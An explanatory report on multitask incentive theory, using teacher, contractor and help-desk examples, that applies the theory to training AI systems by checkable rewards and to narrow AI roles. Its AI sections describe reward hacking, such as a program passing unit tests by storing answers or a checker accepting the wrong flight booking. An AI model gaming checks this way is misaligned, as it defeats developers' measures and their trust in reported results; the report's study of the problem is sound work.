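# Designing Jobs Around What Can Be Measured: Multitask Incentive Theory and Narrow AI Roles

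## The problem of paying for what can be measured

Multitask incentive theory is the part of contract economics that studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the theory its standard form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They showed that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, in some cases so strongly that a flat salary works better than any bonus. They also asked which tasks should go to the same worker, a question outside the scope of the standard incentive model. AI developers now face both problems in a new form, because they train current systems partly by rewarding outputs that a computer can check.

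### The teacher paid by test scores

The leading example in the 1991 paper is a dispute over a proposal to tie American teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and care more about whether their pupils did well. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills covered by standardized tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speaking and writing, so they preferred a fixed wage to a bonus based on the few aspects of achievement a test can measure.

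The opponents' argument applies even to honest teachers. A conscientious teacher with five hours a day and a bonus for arithmetic scores will be tempted to move an hour to arithmetic. Some teachers do cheat. Holmström and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), adds a much larger case from Atlanta, where investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. He regards teaching to the test as a larger part of the debate than cheating. The scandals are good evidence that pressure on a measure can corrupt it, but we can learn little from them about how much writing or curiosity pupils lost, because nobody was measuring those.

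This example illustrates most of the theory's terms. The *principal*, here the school authority, wants work done and sets the rewards. The *agent*, here the teacher, does the work, and the principal cannot fully see the agent's effort. (A tool-using AI system is always called an "AI agent" in this report.) A *task* is a single activity that can take more or less effort and has its own value to the principal. Teaching arithmetic and teaching essay writing are separate tasks. A *job* is the set of tasks for which one worker is responsible.

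The test score is a *performance measure*, a signal of how well the agent did a task, on which the principal can base a reward. If half the class has flu in the week of the test, the score falls however well the teacher taught. Random error of this kind makes the signal imperfect. It is called *measurement noise*, and its size is given by its variance. The *commission rate* is the extra pay per unit of measured performance. If an authority pays $100 for each point the class average rises, the commission rate is $100 a point. A rate of zero means a fixed wage. *Effort distortion* is the shift of effort from unrewarded tasks to rewarded ones.

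A test score can also mislead because the test leaves something out. The effects of flu average out over enough classes and years, but a test with no essay doesn't measure writing, however much data is collected. In his lecture, Holmström distinguishes random error in a measure from poor alignment between the measure and the value the principal wants. The second problem matters more for AI.

### What the one-task model leaves out

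The older theory gave each worker a single task and asked how hard to push. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a level of effort *e* at a private cost *c(e)*, and the principal sees only *x* = *e* + noise. Pay consists of a salary plus a commission rate α on *x*. The agent raises effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, so a higher α gets more work done. But it also exposes the agent's income to the noise, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for that, which the principal ends up paying. If one unit of effort is worth one dollar to the principal, the best commission rate is

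α = 1 / (1 + *rσ²c″*)

where *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, *σ²* is the variance of the noise, and *c″* is the speed at which extra effort becomes more costly. With a perfect measure the noise term vanishes and the agent should keep the whole dollar. If the product *rσ²c″* equals 1, the agent should keep 50 cents. If the noise variance then triples, 25 cents.

This model has only one kind of effort, *e*, so a bonus can increase or reduce it but cannot direct it to the wrong task. The model also cannot be used to decide how to group tasks into jobs, because each worker has only one task.

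The formula also fits ordinary employment badly. It gives a commission rate above zero for any finite amount of noise, yet Holmström observes that most employees are on fixed pay. This mismatch was one of the puzzles that motivated the 1991 paper.

When a job includes a second task, rewards affect how workers divide their time as well as how hard they work. A bonus for arithmetic also gives a teacher a reason to spend less time on essays, and that reason is stronger the more the two compete for the same hours. *Job design*, the choice of which tasks go into which job and which activities the employer forbids in it, also becomes a tool for managing incentives. Holmström and Milgrom point out that if a school can separate basic skills from higher-level thinking, different teachers can teach them at different times of day. The school can then pay the arithmetic teacher by results, since that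 teacher has no essay class to neglect. In his lecture, Holmström credits the economist Derek Neal with promoting a plan of this kind, in which some teachers specialize in soft skills and are not accountable for narrow test results.

The benefit of dividing the work depends heavily on whether the school can separate the tasks. Giving arithmetic and essays to different teachers keeps the arithmetic bonus from drawing effort away from essays, but it doesn't protect the parts of arithmetic teaching that the test misses, such as whether the children come out liking the subject. Holmström and Milgrom make the same point about factories, where a worker can often trade care for speed on the same item, so a manager can't assign quantity to one person and quality to another. They concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks.

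### Training an AI system by reward

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The largest model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights. Developers first set the weights by training the program to predict the next fragment of text in a body of writing, which in DeepSeek's case contained more than 32 trillion fragments.

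Training by reward, or *reinforcement learning*, usually comes afterwards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats with other problems. The developer acts as the principal and the model roughly as the agent, although the "reward" is only a number in a calculation and nobody receives anything.

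The score can come from human judgement, from a second model that imitates human judgement, or from an automatic check, in which case it is called a *verifiable reward*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual settings for verifiable rewards: mathematical answers that software can confirm, formal proofs, factual questions with an entry in a database, games that end in a win or a loss, and computer programs that must pass *unit tests*, which feed the program an input and compare its output with the right one. Fixed checks appeal because they leave no learned judge for the model to fool. The guide names one remaining failure, in which an answer passes the check without being correct.

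That exception is large. Suppose the problem is to write a program that sorts lists, and the check consists of three lists with their sorted versions. A program that only stores those three answers will pass. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that passing the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for correct code. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault, but a pass means only that the program showed none of the faults the test checks for.

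Compared with the school test, a unit test has almost no measurement noise, because the same program normally gets the same verdict every time. Someone who applied the one-task formula would therefore conclude that the reward should be as strong as possible. But the formula has no term for what the test omits, which is the whole problem here. The result can be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the developer meant it to stand for. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the specification of AI rewards close to the principal-agent problem in economics, and Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 model directly to AI training.

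Good checks also cost money, so how measurable a task is depends partly on how much someone has spent on measuring it. *UI-Mate* (2026) concerns AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Each training task needs an instruction, a starting state, a finished state, and a checking program that returns 0 on the starting state and 1 on the finished one. Writing these by hand is expensive because all the pieces have to agree, so *UI-Mate* generates them automatically. A checking program can still meet the 0-and-1 condition without capturing the instruction. If the instruction is to book the cheapest flight, a program that looks only for a booking returns 0 before and 1 after, but it would also accept the most expensive flight. *UI-Mate* therefore uses a separate stage to test whether each checker captures the instruction.

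### Three choices that are easy to merge

A *specialist model* has weights that a developer trained or tuned mainly for one kind of task, while a *generalist model* is a single model trained for many kinds. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists that began as copies of the same base model, including one for reading text in images and one for operating graphical interfaces. After separate training, each led in its own field and trailed outside it.

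A model has a *narrow role* when its deployment restricts it to a bounded task with limited tools. Either kind of model can fill such a role. For example, a company can take a generalist that writes poetry and debugs software, give it invoices to read and no internet access, and accept only the amount due as output. The closest parallel in the 1991 paper is the office rule against personal telephone calls. Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employer finds it easier to forbid an activity outright than to limit it to 2% of working hours.

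A developer decides whether to train on narrow tasks and whether to keep the results as separate sets of weights, and whoever deploys the model decides whether to confine it to a narrow role. A school that hires a mathematics teacher hardly notices these as three decisions, because the teacher's training, mind and timetable arrive together. In AI they can easily be made separately. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then trained one unified model to reproduce what the experts could do. The experts' training was narrow, but the final product has a single set of weights, and customers can use it as broadly or narrowly as they like.

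Figures in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) show why the distinction matters. For a small model with 4 billion weights, five separate training runs, one per field, took a total of 5,220 hours of processor time, while a single run on a mixture of all the fields took 3,042. For a model twice the size, the gap was smaller, at 4,670 hours against 3,138. Separate training therefore took roughly 70% more processor time for the smaller model and 50% more for the larger one. These figures cover only training, not running the finished models.

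Training the smaller model only on mathematics also improved its science. Its score on a test of science questions rose from 57.2 to 61.8, almost level with the 62.2 reached by the version trained on science. A school would not expect a bonus for its mathematics teacher to improve its science teacher, but training a model on one task changes weights that other tasks also use, and in this case the change helped. However, this is only one small model, and a computer can check the science answers too, so the result doesn't show what happens to qualities that no test covers.

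Arguments about narrow AI go wrong when they treat evidence about one of these decisions as evidence about another. One mixed training run is cheaper than five separate ones, which is a good reason to train a generalist. But a hospital that buys the generalist must still decide whether to let it only draft letters or also order drugs and amend patient records.

The arithmetic teacher illustrates the case for the restricted version. If a role contains only work that someone can check well, its supervisor can push hard for results on the measure with less fear that the model is neglecting something else, and mistakes are more likely to be found. Proposals to supply advanced AI as a collection of bounded services rest on a similar hope. One drawback is *hand-off cost*, the time, lost context and errors that arise when work passes between workers or systems. Another is the expense of building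 and running several systems where one would do. A third is that every part may pass its check and the whole still fail, like a pupil with full marks in spelling and grammar who cannot write an essay. The claim to be tested is that narrow roles with checkable outputs may be worth having despite these drawbacks, even when a single generalist would be cheaper to run.

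## How rewarding one task changes effort on another

Paying teachers a bonus for arithmetic results does not always hurt essay writing. The bonus may have no effect on essays if teaching the two subjects takes different kinds of effort, and it may even help if pupils well drilled in arithmetic are easier to teach in every lesson. Holmström and Milgrom's model distinguishes these cases and gives the best rate of performance pay for each.

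### The linear model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of *n* tasks, written *t* = (*t₁*, …, *tₙ*). This effort has a private cost to the agent, *C(t)*, which measures tiredness, boredom and lost free time in money, and it brings the principal a benefit, *B(t)*. Each further unit of effort is harder for the agent than the last and adds less to the principal's benefit.

The principal cannot see the efforts and may not see the benefit either. No school authority observes what a child's curiosity is worth twenty years later. It sees only signals,

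*x* = *μ(t)* + *ε*

where *μ(t)* is the average result that the efforts produce and *ε* is measurement noise with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. There can be fewer signals than tasks, so some tasks may leave no trace in the data at all.

Pay is a salary β plus a commission rate α on each signal. The agent dislikes risk, and the model describes this with the utility function −*e*^(−*r*(pay − *C*)), in which a larger *r* means a stronger dislike. This function is convenient because, with normal noise, the agent values an uncertain income at its average minus ½*r* times its variance. With one signal whose noise has variance *σ²*, a commission α gives pay a variance of *α²σ²*, so the job is worth

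expected pay − *C(t)* − ½*rα²σ²*

to the agent. Doubling the commission quadruples the charge for risk.

The principal keeps *B(t)* minus expected pay. When the two positions are added together, the pay cancels, which leaves a joint surplus of

*B(t)* − *C(t)* − ½*rα²σ²*.

The salary only divides this total between the principal and the agent. The principal can lower the salary until the agent is barely willing to take the job, so the principal does best by making the total as large as possible. But the principal chooses α, and the agent then chooses *t* in his own interest.

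There is a good argument for limiting pay to a salary plus a constant commission. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Someone who has already reached it, or has no hope of doing so, will try to push sales into the next month. A constant commission gives the same incentive throughout the month. Holmström and Milgrom had proved in a 1987 paper that if an agent works continuously and can watch the results accumulate, the best contract is a linear function of the final total. The proof requires the utility function above and a cost of effort that works like a financial cost. They think the model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and they admit to applying it more broadly because it is so easy to use.

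### The best commission when one task goes unmeasured

Suppose task 1 is arithmetic, task 2 is essay writing, and the only signal is *x* = *t₁* + *ε*. Subscripts on *B* and *C* stand for slopes. *B₁* is the school's value from one more unit of arithmetic effort, and *C₁* is the teacher's cost of providing it. *C₁₁* and *C₂₂* are how fast each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The important term is *C₁₂*, the amount by which an extra unit of arithmetic effort raises the cost of an extra unit of essay teaching. It is positive when the tasks compete and negative when doing one makes the other easier.

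The teacher adds arithmetic until its marginal cost, *C₁*, equals the commission, α, and adds essay work until its marginal cost, *C₂*, is zero, because essays earn nothing extra. If a higher commission leads the teacher to do one more unit of arithmetic, the marginal cost of essay work rises by *C₁₂*, and the teacher cuts essay work by *C₁₂*/*C₂₂* units to bring *C₂* back to zero. That cut lowers the marginal cost of arithmetic, which therefore rises by only *C₁₁* − *C₁₂²*/*C₂₂* overall. The commission has to rise by the same amount to get the extra unit.

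For the two parties together, that unit of arithmetic is worth *B₁* − α, its value minus its cost to the teacher. The lost essay work takes away *B₂C₁₂*/*C₂₂*. Nothing offsets that loss, since the last bit of essay work was costing the teacher nothing. The risk charge goes up by *rσ²α*(*C₁₁* − *C₁₂²*/*C₂₂*). At the best commission the gain and the two losses balance, and solving for α gives

α = (*B₁* − *B₂C₁₂*/*C₂₂*) / (1 + *rσ²*(*C₁₁* − *C₁₂²*/*C₂₂*)).

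The numerator is the value of arithmetic minus the value of the essays it displaces, and the denominator is the discount for risk. The formula applies as long as the teacher does some of both tasks, and it reduces to the one-task version if *C₁₂* is zero.

A simple cost function shows how far the answer moves:

*C* = ½*t₁²* + ½*t₂²* + *g·t₁t₂* − *t₁* − *t₂*

The squared terms make each task harder as effort rises. The last two terms mean the teacher enjoys the first part of the work. The number *g*, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the tasks compete. If a unit of arithmetic is worth $1 and *rσ²* = 1, the formula becomes α = (1 − *gB₂*)/(2 − *g²*).

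| Relation between the tasks | Value of a unit of essay work | Best commission | Arithmetic effort, fixed wage → best commission | Essay effort, fixed wage → best commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (*g* = 0) | $1 | 0.50 | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Competing (*g* = 0.5) | $1 | 0.29 | 0.67 → 1.05 | 0.67 → 0.48 |
| Helping each other (*g* = −0.5) | $1 | 0.86 | 2.00 → 3.14 | 2.00 → 2.57 |
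| Competing (*g* = 0.5) | $2 | 0 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.67 |

When the tasks are independent, the school pays a commission of 50 cents per unit of arithmetic without reducing essay work. When the tasks compete, each extra unit of arithmetic displaces half a unit of essay work, so it is worth 50 cents to the school instead of a dollar. That alone would cut the commission to 25 cents. The commission is 29 cents instead because the teacher can now do more arithmetic by doing less essay work, so a given commission produces more arithmetic for the same risk.

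When work on one task makes the other easier, an extra unit of arithmetic brings half a unit of essay work and is worth $1.50. The best commission rises to 86 cents, and the teacher gives both subjects more attention. Knowing only that the school rewards arithmetic and not essays isn't enough to tell whether the policy is sensible. That depends on the sign of *C₁₂*, which reflects how the work feels to the teacher and isn't in the school's data.

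In the last row, each unit of arithmetic work replaces half a unit of essay work that is worth exactly as much. If the school offers 50 cents anyway, arithmetic effort doubles from 0.67 to 1.33 and essay effort halves to 0.33. Test scores would clearly rise, but the total value of the work would stay at $2. The joint surplus would fall from 2.67 to 2.38 because the teacher would have a less agreeable job and a riskier income.

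A better arithmetic test doesn't help here, because removing all the noise makes the denominator 1 but leaves the numerator at zero. Even when essays are worth only $1, a perfect test raises the best commission from 29 cents to 50, compared with the whole dollar in the one-task model. If essays were worth $3, the formula would give a negative rate, a fine for good scores. Holmström and Milgrom point out that such a fine is useless if the agent can lower the measured result without effort. A teacher could do this by telling the class to leave some questions blank, so the lowest useful rate would be zero.

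### Helping one task by paying less for another

The school in this example can encourage essay writing only by paying less for arithmetic, but an employer with some measure of both tasks has two options. Holmström describes an agent whose sales the firm can count exactly, but whose effect on its reputation shows up only in customer feedback. The feedback is a poor measure because unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones, and some important customers have no time to reply. The firm can still pay for the feedback score, or it can pay less for sales so that the agent loses less commission by looking after customers.

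The best contract uses both methods. With the cost function above, *g* = 0.5 and each task worth $1 a unit, the firm would pay the full dollar on each task if feedback were exact. If noise in the feedback makes *rσ²* equal to 1, the best rate falls to 50 cents on feedback and 75 cents on sales. If feedback carries no information, the best rate is zero on feedback and 50 cents on sales. Sales are counted perfectly in all three cases, so the commission on them halves between the first and the last only because feedback gets noisier.

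When the tasks compete and feedback is noisy, it is always worth cutting the sales commission slightly below $1, even though a $1 commission works perfectly as a sales incentive. At $1, the last unit of sales effort brings the firm a dollar and costs the agent a dollar, so losing it does almost no harm, and the time it frees still has value in the neglected task.

The evidence supports the noise terms in these formulas less well than the logic of competing tasks. The one-task theory predicts weaker bonuses where results are more uncertain, but researchers have had trouble confirming this, hence the title of *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002).

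### The home contractor

Holmström and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many contracts contain no incentives. Builders who remodel private homes often finish late, which can be very disruptive for the people living there. Homeowners rarely ask for a lateness penalty, though one would be easy to write and such clauses are common in commercial construction. Holmström and Milgrom argue that commercial building is more standardized, so the buyer can specify the quality and check it. A homeowner can easily tell when work is late but cannot easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

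Let *q* be the contractor's attention to these unmeasured qualities and *d* the effort that goes into finishing on time. The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that the contractor's cost, *C*(*q* + *d*), depends only on total effort, so an hour of one kind feels the same as an hour of the other. The second is that *B*(0, *d*) = 0, where *B* is the job's value to the owner, so a job finished on time with no care at all is worth nothing. The contractor will gladly do an amount of work *T*, because *C* falls until total effort reaches *T* and then rises.

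Under these assumptions, Proposition 1 in the paper holds that the best contract pays a fixed wage. The proof compares it with the alternatives.

With a fixed wage, the contractor works *T* hours and doesn't care how they are divided, so the owner can ask for the best split. The surplus is the job's value, which is positive, minus *C*(*T*), with no deduction for risk.

Any commission above zero pays the contractor for time spent on the deadline but not for time spent on quality, which is just as tiring. He therefore sets *q* to zero, and the job becomes worthless. His cost is still at least *C*(*T*), because *T* is the amount of work he likes best, so the surplus is smaller than under the fixed wage.

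A negative commission rewards lateness, so the contractor stops working on the deadline and spends all *T* hours on quality. The owner could have asked for that split under the fixed wage. The negative commission therefore gains the owner nothing and may add risk.

The proof holds even if the contractor has no fear of risk (*r* is zero) or the owner can measure the completion date perfectly. In the one-task model, either condition would justify the strongest possible incentive.

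Because the contractor has no preference between the two kinds of work, a one-cent bonus does as much damage as a thousand-dollar one. Real builders presumably give up care more gradually, as the teacher does in the table. As *g* approaches 1, the teacher's hours become interchangeable, as the contractor's are, and the best commission shrinks towards zero if the subjects are equally valuable. At *g* = 0.9 it is 8 cents. The commission formula is the better guide to ordinary jobs, and it more often gives a weak bonus than none.

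The explanation of building contracts is also less certain than the proof. Holmström and Milgrom mention another explanation in a footnote, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and each change would cancel an agreed completion date. That would explain why contracts leave out the date even if homeowners had no fear that a deadline would lower quality.

They apply the argument more widely. Factories that pay by the piece tend to watch quality closely, as one would expect from the model. If a firm rewards people for individual projects, they may neglect team projects, where nobody can tell who contributed what. In a 1999 survey of research on incentives, Prendergast later drew the general prediction that jobs with many chances for workers to shift their effort between tasks will typically not have explicit pay for performance.

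The best way to pay a worker can depend on who owns the equipment. A delivery driver who uses the firm's van has no financial reason to look after it, and a bonus per parcel would make the neglect worse, so in the model, a fixed wage works best. If the driver owns the van, its resale value already rewards careful driving. The driver may then take too much care of the van and deliver too little, and a large bonus per parcel corrects this.

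### Work people do without a bonus

All of this assumes, as Holmström and Milgrom state explicitly, that people on a fixed wage do some useful work. A worker may enjoy working up to some limit, and only effort beyond that limit requires an incentive. The usual one-task model assumes instead that nobody works without a bonus. This matters little when there is only one task, because the effort a worker would supply anyway doesn't affect the best contract, but with several tasks the assumption can completely change which contract is best.

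If we remove the two terms that make the first part of the work enjoyable from the teacher's cost function and keep *g* at 0.5, he does nothing on a fixed wage. With a commission on arithmetic, he teaches arithmetic and no essays. Since he would not have taught essays anyway, the commission does not reduce essay teaching, and the best commission returns to 50 cents, as if essays did not exist. This is true even if essays are worth $2 a unit, the case in which the willing teacher should have had no commission.

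The amount of work a teacher would do without incentive pay doesn't affect the commission formula, as long as the teacher still does some of both tasks. The terms for enjoyment raise the level of effort but drop out of the slopes used in the formula. The case for weak incentives depends on there being some valuable, unrewarded effort that a bonus could drive away.

The contractor's case depends even more heavily on the assumption. If *T* were zero, a fixed wage would get no work and a deadline bonus would get only worthless work. Neither contract would be worth signing, and the owner would have to find a way to check quality. The model also assumes that the contractor follows the owner's wishes when he has no preference of his own. A fixed wage succeeds only if the worker is willing both to work and to take direction, and the theory assumes both without testing them.

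When even the first moment of work is unpleasant, the agent will make no effort unless the commission at least matches the cost of that first moment, *C′*(0). A commission that high imposes a risk cost of at least ½*r*[*C′*(0)]²*σ²* on him, however little he does. It can therefore be cheaper to leave a small task out of the bonus scheme than to pay for a little effort on it.

Because people differ in what work they do willingly, it also matters whom the principal hires. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, study companies that pursue both financial returns and social impact. They argue that when one goal is easier to measure than the other, a biased manager can be a better choice than one who weighs the two goals as the investors do, which is the usual advice.

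### Precise measures of the wrong thing

In the examples so far, the arithmetic score measured arithmetic fairly, and the trouble came from the other task. George Baker studied measures that are themselves faulty. His *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) showed that when pay depends on something other than the principal's true objective, the contract will generally fall short of the ideal even if the agent doesn't mind risk. In his model, circumstances vary, and the agent knows more about them than the measure records. A mechanic paid per repair can see which machines the factory needs most, but will start with the ones that are quickest to fix. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion, which is Holmström's misalignment, and its risk, which comes from noise.

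Suppose a help desk technician can spend effort on solving customers' problems, which is worth $1 a unit, or on closing tickets without solving anything, which is worth nothing. Each activity costs the technician, in dollars, half the square of the effort spent on it. If the firm could see how much effort went into each, it would get one unit of problem-solving and a surplus of 50 cents.

The firm first considers paying for closed tickets. The count is exact, but it includes abandoned problems as well as solved ones. At a commission of $1, the technician does one unit of each activity. The useful work is worth $1 and the total effort costs $1, so there is no surplus. The best commission is 50 cents, at which the technician does half a unit of each and the surplus is 25 cents.

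The alternative is to pay according to a customer survey in which solved problems are the only work that raises the score, but luck also affects it a good deal. If *rσ²* = 1, the best commission is again 50 cents. The technician does half a unit of useful work and no useless work, and the surplus after the charge for risk is again 25 cents.

The best commission is 50 cents on either measure, so an outsider who saw only the commission could not tell whether noise or manipulation had kept it down. Holmström and Milgrom note that in their own model, a suitable cost of manipulation would lead to exactly the same incentives as noise. But the remedies differ. If the firm surveys ten times as many customers, the variance falls to a tenth, the best commission on the survey rises to 91 cents, and the surplus rises to 45. Counting ten times as many tickets changes nothing, because the count has no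 error. Only a different measure would help, such as one that ignores tickets the customer reopens. A unit test open to reward hacking has the same fault as the ticket count.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, turns the comparison into a formula. When activities are independent and equally costly, the surplus under the best commission is

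ideal surplus × alignment × precision

where both factors run from 0 to 1. To find the alignment, draw one arrow for how much each activity adds to value and another for how much it adds to the measure. Alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between them, a refinement of an index that Baker had proposed. Solving problems is the only thing that adds value, while the ticket count rewards both activities equally, so the arrows are 45 degrees apart and the alignment is ½. The ticket count therefore scores ½ for alignment and 1 for precision, and the survey scores the reverse.

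This formula needs a correction when one activity makes another easier or harder. In Budde's example, a second activity has no value of its own but makes the valuable one easier, as keeping good notes might do for the technician. Ideally, the technician would now spend some time on notes, so a measure that rewards both activities is less misleading than it looks. The angle between the arrows still gives an alignment of ½, but the efforts the measure produces are closer to the ideal, and the corrected figure is ¾. Budde compares this measure with a perfectly aligned one that has half the noise variance. If the agent dislikes risk enough (*r* above 2 in his units), the principal does better with the distorted measure, because the agent's effort moves it so much more strongly that the noise matters less.

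A measure that resembles the goal is not always the better one to pay for, and to choose well, a principal has to know how the agent will respond to it. Firms do seem to weigh several properties of a measure at once. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examines contracts for managers of car dealerships, recording risk and distortion separately, and finds that both affect how the firms design bonuses.

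## How tasks are sorted into jobs or excluded from them

An employer who cannot find a better measure can still change the job. A school can give arithmetic and essays to different teachers, and it can forbid teachers to mark private pupils' homework during school hours. Holmström and Milgrom analyse the division of work using a model of an employer with many tasks and two workers with the same abilities and tastes, and they analyse forbidden activities using a model of one worker who has interests of his own.

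### One person for each task

In the two-worker model, the tasks are so small and numerous that the employer can divide them up in almost any way. Each task has its own performance measure, and the random errors in different measures are unrelated. How tired a worker gets depends only on his total hours. Two people may work on the same task, but the measure then reflects their combined hours and doesn't show how much each person worked.

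Suppose the employer has already decided how many hours each task should get. It then has to obtain those hours at the lowest total cost, which includes compensating workers for both their effort and the risk in their pay. A worker will put time into a task only if another hour on it earns him enough to make up for the added effort. Since every task is equally tiring, all the tasks in his job must earn the same per hour, or he would drop any that earned less.

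According to Proposition 5, the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. For example, two tasks might each need an hour of work and have a noise variance of 1, with the workers' aversion to risk, *r*, also equal to 1. The cost of working *t* hours is ½*t²*, so someone who works one hour in total has a marginal cost of $1 an hour, and the commission has to be $1.

If both workers divide their hour equally between the tasks, each needs the full $1 commission on both, even though each does only half the work on each task. This is because a worker deciding whether to put in another minute compares the pay for that minute with the effort it takes. Each worker's pay then has a variance of 2, and the charges for risk add up to $2. If each worker takes one whole task instead, the hours and the commission stay the same, but each worker's pay depends on one noisy measure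 instead of two, so the charges fall to $1.

In the general proof, the employer makes the same swap with many tasks, giving each shared task to one worker while keeping each worker's total hours the same. Holmström describes the saving as avoiding the fixed cost of adding a second person. Someone who already has enough incentive to do half a project can do the rest without bearing any more risk. He thinks this may be one reason organizations like to make a single person responsible for a piece of work.

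The same problem arises when people rotate between jobs. If a project's results appear only after the first person has moved on, the employer has to keep that person's pay tied to results under their successor, and both workers bear the risk. But rotation also lets the employer learn how difficult a task is by seeing two people do it. The rule against sharing tasks depends on the model. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, finds circumstances in which sharing poorly measured tasks among several workers is best.

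### Which tasks belong together

Once each task belongs to one person, the employer has to decide which tasks to combine. Under Proposition 6, if one worker has a lighter load than the other, that worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should get the rest.

The employer does better to put tasks with noisy measures in the job with the shorter day, because that job has the lower commission. Work becomes harder as the hours add up, so the worker with the longer day needs a higher commission on every task. A high commission creates no risk when the measure is exact. When the measure is noisy, the employer has to pay the worker for bearing risk, and that payment grows with the square of the commission.

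"Hardest to measure" has a precise meaning here. For task *k*, let *σ²(k)* be the variance of the noise, *μ′(k)* the amount by which an extra hour of work raises the measure, and *t(k)* the number of hours the task needs. The noise-to-signal ratio is

*n(k)* = *σ²(k)* / *μ′(k)²*

and the employer ranks tasks by

*ρ(k)* = *n(k)* / *t(k)*.

*μ′* matters because a measure that hardly responds to work requires a large commission. If an extra hour raises a score by half a point instead of a whole one, the commission per point has to double, and the same noise in the score costs four times as much.

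The index divides by *t(k)* because hours in the lighter job are scarce. That job can keep its low commission only while it stays light, so the employer should use its hours where each one reduces risk the most. Suppose a quarterly report has a noise-to-signal ratio of 6 and takes 12 hours, while a customer call has a ratio of 2 and takes one hour. The report is three times as noisy, but its index is only ½, compared with 2 for the call. Twelve calls would fit into the time the report takes, and their ratios add up to 24, so the calls should go into the lighter job first. The employer works down the ranking until that job is full and gives the remaining tasks to the other worker.

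Proposition 7 explains why two identical people should have different loads, which Proposition 6 leaves open. Equal loads are never the cheapest arrangement unless every task has the same index.

To see why, suppose the total amount of work is 1, spread evenly over the tasks. Half the tasks are measured exactly, and the other half are measured with a noise variance of 4. An extra unit of effort raises any measure by one unit, each worker's cost is ½*t²*, and *r* is 1.

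With equal loads, each worker does ½ and needs a commission of ½. Their effort costs 2 × ½ × (½)² = ¼. Risk costs ½ × (½)² × 4 = ½ per unit of noisy work, so the half unit of noisy work adds another ¼, for a total of ½. Who does the noisy tasks doesn't affect the total, because both workers have the same commission.

Now let one worker start with all the noisy tasks and the other with all the exact ones, and move an amount ε of noisy work from the first worker to the second. The total cost becomes

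½ − ε + 6ε².

For a small move, the saving is roughly ε, while the loss depends on ε² and is much smaller. The loads are now slightly unequal, which hardly changes the cost of effort. But the commission is now lower on almost all the noisy work and higher mainly on work with exact measures, where raising it adds no risk.

The cost is lowest when ε is 1/12. One worker then does 5/12 of the work, all of it noisy, for a commission of 5/12. The other does 7/12, made up of all the exact work and the last 1/12 of the noisy work, for a commission of 7/12. The total cost falls from 1/2 to 11/24, or by about 8%.

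| Division of the work | Cost of effort | Charge for risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loads, any assignment of tasks | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 5/12 and 7/12, only noisy work in the lighter job | 0.257 | 0.201 | 0.458 |
| 5/12 and 7/12, half the work in each job noisy | 0.257 | 0.271 | 0.528 |
| 5/12 and 7/12, only exact work in the lighter job | 0.257 | 0.340 | 0.597 |

Sorting the tasks saves money only if the jobs also carry unequal loads, while changing the loads alone makes matters worse. The sorting is still incomplete, because the heavier job keeps a little noisy work that would make the loads equal again if it were moved to the lighter job.

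Neither worker is worse off than the other. Average pay has to cover the effort and risk of each job. Here it is about 0.23 for each worker, because the one with the shorter day bears more of the risk.

Holmström and Milgrom mention a related result by John Minahan, whose model has two tasks that are easy to measure and two that are hard. The employer can reward only the sum of the results in a job, not each task separately. In this model, too, it is better not to mix the two kinds in one job.

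### Saving on risk and preventing neglect

Holmström and Milgrom explain the value of sorting in terms of neglect, as with the arithmetic teacher who has no essay class. But the saving of 1/24 in the example does not come from preventing neglect, since every task gets the same number of hours before and after the change. No task was neglected even in the mixed jobs, because each had some measure and the employer paid whatever commission was needed to keep the worker on it. The possibility of neglect affects the calculation only by forcing the employer to pay the same per hour for every task in a job.

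The employer saves on compensation for risk. If the workers did not mind risk, there would be nothing to save, and any assignment of tasks with equal loads would be cheapest. A similar saving might remain if such workers could manipulate their measures. In the earlier help desk example, the effort a technician wastes on closing unsolved tickets costs half the square of the commission, the same as the compensation for risk when *rσ²* is 1.

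Showing the gain from preventing neglect requires a different example, in which one kind of work cannot be measured. Two workers look after a set of machines. Working *t* hours a day costs each of them ½(*t* − 4)², so each will gladly work four hours a day without any commission. Running the machines produces output worth $2 an hour, which the employer can count exactly. The employer cannot measure cleaning and oiling, which we can call care. The first four hours of care a day, across both workers, are worth $4 an hour, and any more is worth nothing.

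If both workers do both kinds of work on a fixed wage, they work eight hours between them at no cost and follow the employer's instructions. Four hours of care are worth $16 and four hours of output are worth $8, for a total of $24.

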